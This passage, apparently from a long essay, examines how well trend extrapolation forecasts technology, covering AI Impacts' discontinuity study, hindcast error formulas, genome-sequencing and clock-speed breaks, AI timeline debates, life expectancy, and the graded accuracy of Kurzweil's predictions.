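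Nuclear weapons made the biggest jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945 they became about 4,500 times as powerful, which AI Impacts equates with some 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace suggests several possible reasons: physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material before it works at all, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project. However, the jump might not show up in a price-performance series. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost is weak.

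The size of the telegraph's jump depended just as heavily on the choice of measure. Before 1858, the fastest way to get a message from New York to London was a ship that took more than a week. The first cable needed 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts measured the time for a message of 140 characters and found a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. The cable worked for only about a month, and its replacement in 1866 brought a second jump, of 1,335 years. The total capacity of transatlantic cables grew fairly smoothly.

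Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, took about 16 hours and averaged roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The general speed record for aircraft had no discontinuity that year. Similarly, the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets separately could have predicted this jump.

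The size of the Great Eastern's jump depends on which curve is used for the earlier trend. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. The only long data series available, for British warships, fits a hyperbolic curve better, and the ship was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic curve rises to infinity in the late 1860s, but no one built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

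Many of the ten events set a record in a single feature, such as size or speed, that a determined builder could increase at the expense of other qualities. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but its shells were small and it could hardly hit anything smaller than a city. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and none of them had a large discontinuity. Price-performance has more in common with these six than with the single-feature trends, which should reassure forecasters a little. Discontinuities were also less common in trends that kept one shape. Only about half of those 20 trends had one, while all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others did.

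Grace reports, as a quick observation, that the growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. This finding matters most for predicting dates. If the pattern is real, an upward jump is a reason to expect faster growth afterwards, and a forecaster who moves the line up without making it steeper will still predict dates that are too late.

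### From suspected cases to a base rate

On average, each trend had 0.001 large and robust discontinuities a year, and 14% of its total progress came from them. If that were the true base rate, a trend would have about a 2% chance of such a discontinuity in the next 20 years. But AI Impacts chose most of these trends because somebody already suspected a jump, so the rate is at most a loose upper bound for similar trends, as AI Impacts acknowledges.

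The annual rate may still be too low for modern technology. Some of the series go back thousands of years, but only one of the ten events, the pyramid, dates from before 1858. The other nine account for 11 large and robust discontinuities. If the 38 series have on average a century of data since 1800, the rate for that period is about 0.3% a year, three times the published rate. AI Impacts may also have missed real breaks in messy data. Book prices fell steeply after the invention of the printing press, but AI Impacts did not count this as a robust discontinuity because prices had apparently fallen about as steeply when paper replaced parchment.

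The search also covered only unusually fast progress, so it cannot show how often progress stops. For nearly four thousand years after the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller. The aircraft speed series ends with a 1976 record that no jet has officially beaten. Neither halt is among the 88 discontinuities.

To avoid selecting technologies already suspected of discontinuities, independent researcher Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He judged each mainly from its Wikipedia article and concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the list. Assuming that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated that 8% of technologies have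 a large and robust discontinuity at some point.

Leaving out printing, Sempere found that the big discontinuities came an average of 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it was older. From this he estimated an annual rate of about 1% for technologies that have a discontinuity at all, and so about 0.1% for technologies in general. This matches AI Impacts' figure, but the two estimates are not fully independent, since Sempere's assumed third appears to come from AI Impacts' 32%. The 88-year average also leaves out technologies whose first big discontinuity has yet to come. Including them would lengthen the average and lower the annual rate.

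Readers of Sempere's survey disputed the base rate in the comments. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the 32% was the wrong figure to use because it applied to cases that had already survived some screening. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible big discontinuities, and had found large and robust discontinuities in three. Using three in seven instead of a third would raise his 8% to about 10%. But the researcher thought the rate for any particular trend should be much lower, because an entry as broad as "robotics" contains many technologies and a jump in any of them would count. To check, Sempere sorted his list into broad and narrow entries, and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones. This check is rough because it relies on one person's judgment of 50 technologies.

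Another commenter thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was nearly useless, because a historian with enough archives and hindsight can find some measure on which even the Industrial Revolution looks smooth. The commenter preferred to ask whether other people had time to react, since large ships appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not looked for smooth measures. He had counted radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it step by step during the Second World War. The commenter has a good point about how societies experience new technology, but a forecaster who extrapolates price-performance needs to know whether that series will depart from its trend, and public surprise is a poor guide to that.

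The disagreement over method changes the estimated base rate of discontinuities from 8% to 10%, while counting "large and robust" discontinuities instead of "big" ones lowers it from 24% to 8%. Anyone who quotes a base rate therefore needs to define "discontinuity".

### Forecasting the past

Hindcast errors include the effects of any breaks in the series, so they directly measure how much jumps worsen forecasts, which a count of jumps does not show.

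Nagy and colleagues used their data on 62 technologies to compare six formulas. For each technology, they fitted every formula to the data up to an earlier year and compared its forecasts with the later data. The formulas were Moore's law, which they used to mean any exponential fall in cost over time; Wright's law; Wright's law with a one-year delay; a formula based on annual production; and two combinations. One of the combinations fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas.

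A forecaster gains little by checking one of these two laws against the other. When Lafond and colleagues later tested both on historical data, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

Errors also grew quickly as forecasts extended further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

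Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*).

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is its average change per year, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks accumulate in a random walk because each one shifts the cost in every later year, whereas in an ordinary fitted trend the cost returns to the line after a bad year.

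Suppose a forecaster has *m* past yearly changes, averages them to get an estimate *μ̂*, and extends that rate *τ* years ahead. The forecast error is then

*τ*(*μ* − *μ̂*) + the sum of the next *τ* shocks.

If the shocks are independent, their sum has variance *K*²*τ*. The average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and extending it for *τ* years multiplies that by *τ*². Adding the two parts gives

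variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

In short forecasts most of the error comes from new shocks, but once *τ* exceeds *m*, most of it comes from misestimating the growth rate. Estimating *K* also multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is a small increase unless the data are very short.

The price of a transistor makes a good example. Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data, which gives *m* = 37. The logarithm of the price fell by 0.50 a year, so the price halved about every 17 months, and *K* was 0.24. For a forecast 20 years ahead,

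*τ* + *τ*²/*m* = 20 + 400/37 = 30.8,

and the standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √30.8 = 1.33. The central forecast is that the price falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. One standard deviation means that the forecast is wrong by a factor of 3.8, and two mean a factor of 14. Because the price falls so fast, even an error of two standard deviations moves the date at which it reaches a given level by only about five years.

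Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies. Basing each forecast on only the five latest yearly changes let them make 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted but were about twice as large, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over to the next, with a strength of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well at almost every horizon. The match is partly built in, because they chose 0.63 to produce it. Averaging estimates from the individual series gave 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. In the transistor example, using 0.63 widens the error at two standard deviations from a factor of 14 to about 37, or, measured in time, from about five years to about seven.

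Farmer and Lafond's results are the strongest evidence for extrapolation. Several of the series contain obvious breaks, but a formula with one adjustment still described the forecast errors well. Forecasts also became more accurate when they used up to 16 past changes instead of five, as expected if growth rates are fairly stable. They found some sign that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, where they had much less data.

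However, the formula does not allow for a lasting change in the growth rate. If the price of a transistor stopped falling and stayed level for 20 years, the forecast would be off by 10 on the logarithmic scale. That is more than five standard deviations even with the wider margin, so it is practically impossible under the model. Hutcheson claims that each transistor is now getting more expensive, which would be a change of this kind. The model gives a higher probability of a stall when the trend is slow. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

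### Newer tests, on panels and rockets

Their solar forecast has done well so far. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and at a continued fall of about 10% a year, they would cost about $0.30 by 2023. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, cite an actual price of $0.31 in 2023 dollars, or about $0.24 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was about a quarter too high, a much smaller error than the formula allows for.

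Terzi and Nicoli also ran a hindcast on the cost of reaching orbit, using 4,405 rocket launches between 1960 and 2025. They fitted Wright's law to the data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years under several assumptions about how fast launches would grow. The best forecast assumed that launches would keep growing as they had over the previous 30 years, and actual costs stayed within its margin of error until 2023. The method generally predicted smaller falls in cost than occurred, though. They found an upward break in 2010, which they link to the arrival of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, and another for solar panels in 2006.

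The launch data also contain a long stall. Between 1960 and the early 1970s, the cost of putting a kilogram in orbit fell from $87,000 to about $20,000, halving roughly every six years. Then the United States ended the Apollo programme and retired its Saturn V rocket, and the cost stayed about the same until the early 1990s. At the earlier pace it would have fallen to about $2,000 by then, but even in 2025 it was $3,868. A forecast that extrapolated launch costs would have been far too optimistic in 1972 and too pessimistic in 2005.

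Even so, extrapolation often predicts better than experts do. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison in which experience curves such as Wright's law forecast energy costs more accurately than experts did. The advantage is less certain for technologies that have only just reached the market. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that equally defensible models can give materially different costs even when they assume the same learning rate. One reason is that the models differ on how much the makers of one design learn from those of another.

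### Trends that nobody could test

Hindcasts need long series of falling costs, so they tend to leave out technologies that disappointed people. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. Its cost in the United States doubled or tripled, and for decades experts' forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. A forecaster in the 1950s who expected nuclear power to become cheaper could not have known that it would later be excluded.

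Nearly three-quarters of the remaining 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and many of those series stop abruptly because the data come from a book published in 1972. Over the next two years, the price of oil, a raw material for many of these chemicals, roughly quadrupled. The hindcasts therefore leave out a severe test for much of the sample.

A technology that fails early may leave no data series. In the 1970s several companies expected magnetic bubble memory, which stores data as tiny magnetic spots in a thin film, to replace hard disks, but it lost to cheaper rivals during the 1980s. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of cost and production data without a gap, so a product that sold for only six years would not qualify. Sempere's list also underrepresents failed technologies, because histories of technology tend to include inventions that mattered.

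Pooling many series also helps less with rare events than the thousands of forecasts might suggest, because many of the forecasts overlap and the underlying series mostly cover the second half of the twentieth century. If a war between great powers or a collapse of world trade happens once in 200 years, all the series could easily miss it.

### The price of a genome

DNA sequencing is a good example of an upward break in a modern cost series. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, has tracked the cost at the centres it funds, and DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reproduces the figures from September 2001 to May 2022. The cost of a human-sized genome fell at three very different rates:

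| Period | Start | End | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | about $500 | 33 months |

Until late 2007, the centres used a refined version of a method the biochemist Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s. In January 2008, the series switches to newer machines that read enormous numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. The figures from then on are also for an easier task, sequencing a person's genome with an existing human genome as a guide rather than assembling one from nothing. This change of task may exaggerate the break, but it can hardly explain most of a 900-fold fall in four years.

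In 2007, a forecaster who extended the existing trend would have expected a $1,000 genome in about 2028, but it arrived around 2015. Under AI Impacts' method, this would probably not count as a discontinuity. The largest fall between two consecutive cost figures, from $7.1 million to $3.1 million, equalled only about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Sequencing gradually got 12 years ahead of its old trend by late 2011. A change in slope can therefore bring a technology forward by more than a decade without a single jump large enough to count as a discontinuity.

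The new pace did not last either. If the cost had kept halving every five months after 2011, a genome in 2022 would have cost about a hundredth of a cent. Instead the decline became slower than Moore's law, and *DNA storage* (2025) describes the price as levelling off at $500 to $600. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, announced an upgrade that it says makes a $60 genome possible. A manufacturer's headline price is not directly comparable with NHGRI's figures, which include labour, equipment and overheads. Even allowing for that, the plateau was probably not the end of the decline, although someone might reasonably have fitted an S-curve with a nearby ceiling before the announcement.

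### Clock speed

The best-known downward break in computing concerns clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's 486 processor ran at 25 megahertz in 1989, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004. Speed therefore rose 152-fold in about 15 and a half years, doubling roughly every two years and two months. The trend then broke, and in 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only about 1.6 times the 2004 speed. At the earlier pace, it would have reached around 1,900 gigahertz.

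The cause was heat. The power that a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly

*P* = *C* · *V*² · *f*,

where *C* is the capacitance, or the amount of charge the circuits hold per volt, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how to avoid overheating as transistors shrink. If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions, they can also halve its capacitance and voltage and double its speed. Its power then falls to ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter. Four such transistors fit in the space of the old one, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before.

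This worked only as long as the voltage could keep falling. By the early 2000s, transistors were so small and their voltages so low that they leaked significant current even when switched off. Lowering the voltage further made the leakage much worse, so raising the clock speed now made chips hotter. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 gigahertz Pentium 4, and chipmakers began putting several slower processors, or cores, on each chip instead.

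The industry had not planned for this. Its 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010. But that same year Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior Intel engineer, warned a conference that if chips continued on their course, they would soon give off as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor.

Kurzweil's forecast did not fail when clock speeds stalled, because he counts all the calculations that $1,000 buys, however many cores perform them. Transistor counts also kept growing. A Pentium 4 of 2004 had about 125 million transistors, and doubling every two years for 20 years would bring that to 128 billion. The largest chips had passed that number by 2024. But extra cores speed up a program only if programmers can divide its work into parts that run at the same time. For a program that must run its steps one after another, the stall was a break in the trend, and a chart of total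 calculations per dollar would not show it.

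## Whether cheaper computing brought the predicted technologies

Kurzweil's best-known predictions are about thinking machines, medicines that stop ageing and wearable computers. A chart of price-performance shows only how many calculations a dollar buys, so each prediction also depends on an assumption about what cheap computing makes possible. Enough of his dates have passed to check many of these assumptions.

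### Hardware or software

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) thought that machine intelligence would follow computing power fairly directly. Evolution had produced minds through small steps that required no understanding. As computers got faster, he expected engineers to repeat those steps about ten million times as quickly, without needing great theories. A "universal robot", a person-sized machine programmable for almost any simple chore, would need about 5,000 MIPS and might arrive by 2010. A second generation, with 100,000 MIPS, would have computing power comparable to a mouse's and learn from experience. A third, with 5 million MIPS, would be comparable to a monkey and rehearse its actions in simulation.

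The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time. The fastest desktop processors passed 100,000 MIPS in 2010, which should have been enough for his second generation of robots, but nobody could buy even the first. His prediction of small robot vacuum cleaners was more accurate. The Roomba went on sale in 2002, although it used far less computing than he had planned for because it wandered around the room instead of mapping it.

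In 2010 Chalmers argued that hardware trends are a poor guide to when AI will arrive, because he thought the main bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Two years later a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers at the University of Toronto had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, using a type of network and a training method that dated from the 1980s. Much of the right algorithm had existed for over twenty years, but researchers had lacked the computing power and the labelled images to make it work. This supports Moravec, although researchers have since made important software inventions too, such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

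Each side was partly right. A rule-based program from 1997 would be no more intelligent on a modern computer and would only give the same answers sooner. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, and the fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed more than 400,000 years to perform that many.

### The brain as a yardstick

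Yudkowsky attacked the practice of predicting when AI will arrive from comparisons with the brain in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". His main target was a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a mind, rather than to run one as Moravec had, and put even odds on transformative AI by about 2050.

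Yudkowsky objected that brains and AI programs use computing so differently that equal amounts need not give equal results. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. He also argued that AI will require less computing as its designers learn more, and that evolution needed an enormous amount because no knowledge guided it. He expected AI well before Cotra's middle date, but he did not think anyone could calculate when.

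The joke goes a little too far, because giving neural networks more computing, unlike giving computers more electricity, has made them more capable. But Yudkowsky was right that the brain is a poor unit of measurement. By Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years. OpenAI used about 200 times as many to train GPT-4, which still could not do many things that a thirty-year-old can.

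The software engineer Luu makes a simpler complaint about Bio Anchors in *Futurist predictions*, a long review of forecasters. The Bio Anchors probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% if computing stops getting cheaper after 2025 to 88% if computing becomes free. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a forecast of computing costs, which Luu considers a guess by people who are not experts on chips.

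Moravec's forecast of computing costs was good. He expected cheap machines to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 2020s, and by 2025 a graphics card costing about $1,000 could do that many of the simple calculations neural networks use. But at that speed, training GPT-4 would take about 6,000 years. Today's AI exists because companies bought tens of thousands of much more expensive processors and ran them together for months. In 1998 Moravec saw no reason for anyone to spend so much on imitating people. Even someone who knew the future price of computing exactly would have had to guess how much of it companies would buy.

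By late 2026 the software had improved enormously. *Is This the Singularity?* reports that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and that Anthropic's models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May. Chalmers's bottleneck has largely disappeared for work of this kind. Moravec, however, expected machines to pass through the stages of a reptile, a mouse and a monkey before they reasoned like people, but they solved famous mathematical problems before they could reliably do housework.

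Software may now also be changing the pace of progress in ways that forecasts based only on hardware would miss. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the research organisation METR studied why AI progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

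### Drugs per billion dollars

Kurzweil expected biology to become an information technology and so to improve at the pace of computing. Biology's tools did improve at that pace. Sequencing a genome became far cheaper, and robots could test huge numbers of molecules in the time a chemist once needed to test a few.

Developing new drugs became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over sixty years it fell about 80-fold, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew at least a billionfold. They named the pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's name spelled backwards.

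"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) suggests several causes. A new drug has to be better than the old ones, many of which are now cheap, and regulators demand more evidence after drug safety disasters. Companies tend to add staff and projects when they have money. Researchers may also have overestimated how much they would gain from testing more molecules against a single target in the body, since a drug can act on its target as intended and still not help the patient.

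This last possibility explains how one step can become thousands of times cheaper without lowering the total cost. Suppose that a third of all spending goes to finding candidate drugs and the rest to testing them on people, and that one candidate in ten succeeds. If finding candidates becomes free, each approved drug costs a third less. If researchers instead learn to pick better candidates, so that one in five succeeds, each approved drug costs half as much. AI could therefore help more by predicting which drugs will work than by producing more of them to test.

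In 2020 Scannell and other researchers reported that the decline in drug research productivity had stopped in about 2010 and that productivity had since risen somewhat. They attributed part of the improvement to better genetic information about the causes of disease, so cheap sequencing may have helped, though decades later than its enthusiasts expected. Anyone who had extended Eroom's law indefinitely would have failed to predict this improvement, just as enthusiasts for the new tools failed to predict the decline.

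### Life expectancy and escape velocity

Life expectancy has followed a much simpler curve than Kurzweil's. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel plotted women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest each year since 1840. It rose in a nearly straight line, by almost three months a year, from 45 years in Sweden to about 85 in Japan. Experts had repeatedly announced a maximum for life expectancy, and some country had exceeded each one an average of five years after its announcement.

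Kurzweil described the same history as exponential. In *Where will technology lead us?* (2002), he said that people gained a few days of life expectancy per year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks in the nineteenth and almost half a year by his own time. He expected the gain to exceed a year per year within ten years. But life expectancy in the leading countries was already rising by about three months a year in the 1840s. Luu found that when Kurzweil wrote, the gain was only about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up.

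Kurzweil's predicted date for longevity escape velocity has moved later almost as fast as time has passed. In 2001 and 2002 he expected it by about 2012, and Luu cites a 2016 prediction of 2029. In 2024 he gave a range of 2029 to 2035, and Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the early 2030s. His estimate of the current pace fell from almost six months of life expectancy gained per year in 2002 to four in 2024, although he had expected the pace to more than double in that time.

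A little mathematics shows how far away escape velocity is. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, a regularity that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. If medicine also lowers the risk at every age by a steady percentage, the death rate at age *x* in year *t* is

*μ*(*x*, *t*) = *A* · e^(*bx* − *ρt*),

where *b* is about 0.087 and *ρ* is the rate of medical progress. A person gets a year older every year, so their own risk grows at the rate *b* − *ρ*. Life expectancy rises by roughly *ρ*/*b* years per year. It reaches one year per year when *ρ* equals *b*, which means that the risk of dying at each age has to halve every eight years.

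In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate took nearly seventy years to halve, from 1950 to 2019. That makes *ρ* about 0.010, and the formula gives a gain in life expectancy of 0.12 years per year. The actual gain was 0.15, partly because fewer babies died. Medical progress would have to be more than eight times as fast to reach escape velocity.

People would still die after reaching escape velocity. Someone who reached it at an age when 1% of people die each year would continue to face that risk and would live another hundred years on average. *Machines of Loving Grace* attributes to Kurzweil the belief that anyone alive in 2029 will still be alive in 2529. At a constant risk of 1% a year, fewer than one person in a hundred would live that long, so the prediction requires death rates to keep falling long after escape velocity.

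Recent evidence suggests that the linear rise in life expectancy is slowing. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that life expectancy in ten places, including Japan, Sweden and the United States, had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, and that gains had slowed in nearly all of them after 2010. José Andrade and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using data from 23 rich countries. People born between 1900 and 1938 gained about five and a half months of life expectancy with each successive year of birth. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the researchers forecast gains of two and a half to three and a half months.

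More than half of that slowdown came from trends in deaths before the age of five. So few young children now die in these countries that preventing the remaining deaths can add little, and further gains have to come from longer survival in old age. A treatment that slowed ageing could still produce an upward break, but the trend gives no reason to expect such a break by 2035.

### Scores from 94% to 7%

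Most attempts to score Kurzweil use *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, his 1999 book, which describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. The results differ enormously:

| Graders | Predictions | Year predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 2009 | 94% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 | 2009 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% of ratings true or weakly true |
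| A second group of volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 30% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 2019 | 24% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 | mostly 2009 and 2019 | 7% correct |

Kurzweil made the first count of his correct predictions after a blogger listed seven for 2009 that seemed wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that he replied by calling 89 of the 108 predictions entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, by which he meant they would come true within a few years. His fuller review later that year rated 115 of 147 predictions entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a combined 86%.

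Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, recruited nine volunteers to grade Kurzweil's 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer graded all of them, while the others chose how many to do. A separate group, recruited through a website that awarded points for good deeds, graded more harshly. Under the plan in *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, each volunteer would receive all 105 statements for 2019 in random order, and 24 of the 34 who took part graded every one. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

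Luu used the list of predictions on Wikipedia that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86% figure. He read each prediction literally, counted near misses as wrong and left out those too vague to judge. He found four correct out of 59.

Much of the gap comes from differences in what counts as one prediction. The same descriptions of 2009 became 108, 147 or 172 predictions depending on who divided them. Luu kept sentences whole and required every part to be true. He gave no credit for the prediction that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the book-sized ones had come true. If a sentence makes three independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being right, a grader who splits it will give it an average score of 60%, but one who keeps it whole will mark it true only 22% of the time.

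Kurzweil also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted displays built into eyeglasses, and he counted this as correct because some existed and he had not said they would be common. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he claimed that many or most chips were already three-dimensional. IEEE Spectrum cites a market survey which projected that even by 2015, three-dimensional chips would make up about 25% of memory chips and 6% of other chips.

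Luu thinks Armstrong's percentages are too favorable because they pool all the ratings. When he instead averaged the ratings for each 2019 prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true. But averaging pulls every prediction toward the middle of the scale, so it also cut the share rated plainly false from 52% to about 30%. Only 32 of the 105 averaged 4.5 or more, the range that counted as false. Luu adds that some volunteers skipped questions, but when Armstrong left those volunteers out of the 2019 set, the totals hardly changed.

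Kurzweil's figure of 86% is not credible, since no group of outside graders rated even half of his predictions true. Luu's 7% fairly measures how often the predictions came true exactly as written, but it understates how well Kurzweil saw where technology was heading. Armstrong's figures are the most useful because many people graded the same statements and the results show that Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate twenty years ahead than ten.

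None of these scores accounts for how bold a prediction was. The volunteers gave their best rating for 2019 to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist, and their next best to one that people would use strong encryption while privacy remained a political issue. Luu observes that the four predictions he marked correct were also mostly safe, such as continued economic growth. Someone who makes only safe predictions can score much higher. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the bets in Luu's review, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. But Armstrong suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have described 2019 much less accurately than Kurzweil did.

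Predictions can also come true for reasons other than cheaper computing. Kurzweil expected most teaching and many meetings to take place remotely by 2019. This was false in 2019, but the pandemic made it true in much of the world in early 2020. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

### Which kinds of prediction held

Kurzweil's record looks different when the predictions are sorted by kind:

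| Kind | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computing prices | $1,000 buys a trillion calculations a second in 2009 | Correct, counting graphics cards |
| Computing prices | $4,000 in 1999 dollars buys 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2019 | Too high by a factor of about 40 to 1,800 |
| Software | People routinely use phones that translate speech by 2009 | About ten years late |
| Devices | Computers disappear into clothing and glasses by 2009 | Wrong |
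| Adoption | People create most text by speech in 2009 | Wrong |
| Biology | Life expectancy exceeds 100 by 2019 | Wrong; about 79 in the United States |

Even computing prices, for which Kurzweil had a century of data, had not fallen as far by 2019 as he forecast. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his prediction with a desktop computer that did 11 trillion calculations a second, about 1/1,800 of the number he predicted. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Kurzweil meant the simple calculations of a neural network. About $6,000 worth of graphics cards, the price in his forecast adjusted to 2019 dollars, could do roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ of those a second, still only about 1/40 of his prediction. If computing power doubled every year, as he expected, these gaps would amount to a delay of five to eleven years.

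Luu blames the habit of looking at a curve's shape and ignoring what produces it. When Kurzweil predicted ever faster doubling, lecturers were already teaching undergraduates that the usual gains in processor speed would soon end.

A prediction about adoption can fail even when the price forecast is right. Luu gives the example of Patrick Dixon, another futurist, who correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them. People bought mobile phones instead. Similarly, speech recognition is now good enough for writing most text, but many people still prefer to type, especially when others can hear them.

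Biology has been the weakest area. In the main text of his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted only that angiogenesis inhibitors, drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply, would help to reduce cancer. But elsewhere in the book, an imaginary woman from the future tells him this was an understatement, because such treatments had eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Drugs of this kind did reach patients, but they usually extend life by months.

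An older set of forecasts shows a similar difference between fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technologies they thought likely by 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade the list. They judged about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts good and timely, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright thought steady improvement in the underlying technology had made computing easier to forecast.

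Several of Kurzweil's failed predictions came true later. Phone apps that translate conversations became useful in the late 2010s. He expected driverless cars on highways by 2009, and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. Some readers conclude that he is right about what will happen but about ten years early. Others suspect that everything takes twice as long as he expects. His predicted singularity would move from 2045 to 2055 on the first view and, counting from 1999, to 2091 on the second.

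AI fits neither pattern. Under these rules, human-level AI would come in 2039 or 2059, but the models of 2026 already do work that few experts expected so soon. Kurzweil's date for AI has held up much better than his dates for devices or medicine. His explanation has not held up, because he expected engineers to learn the brain's methods from detailed scans, and they succeeded without such scans.

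### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

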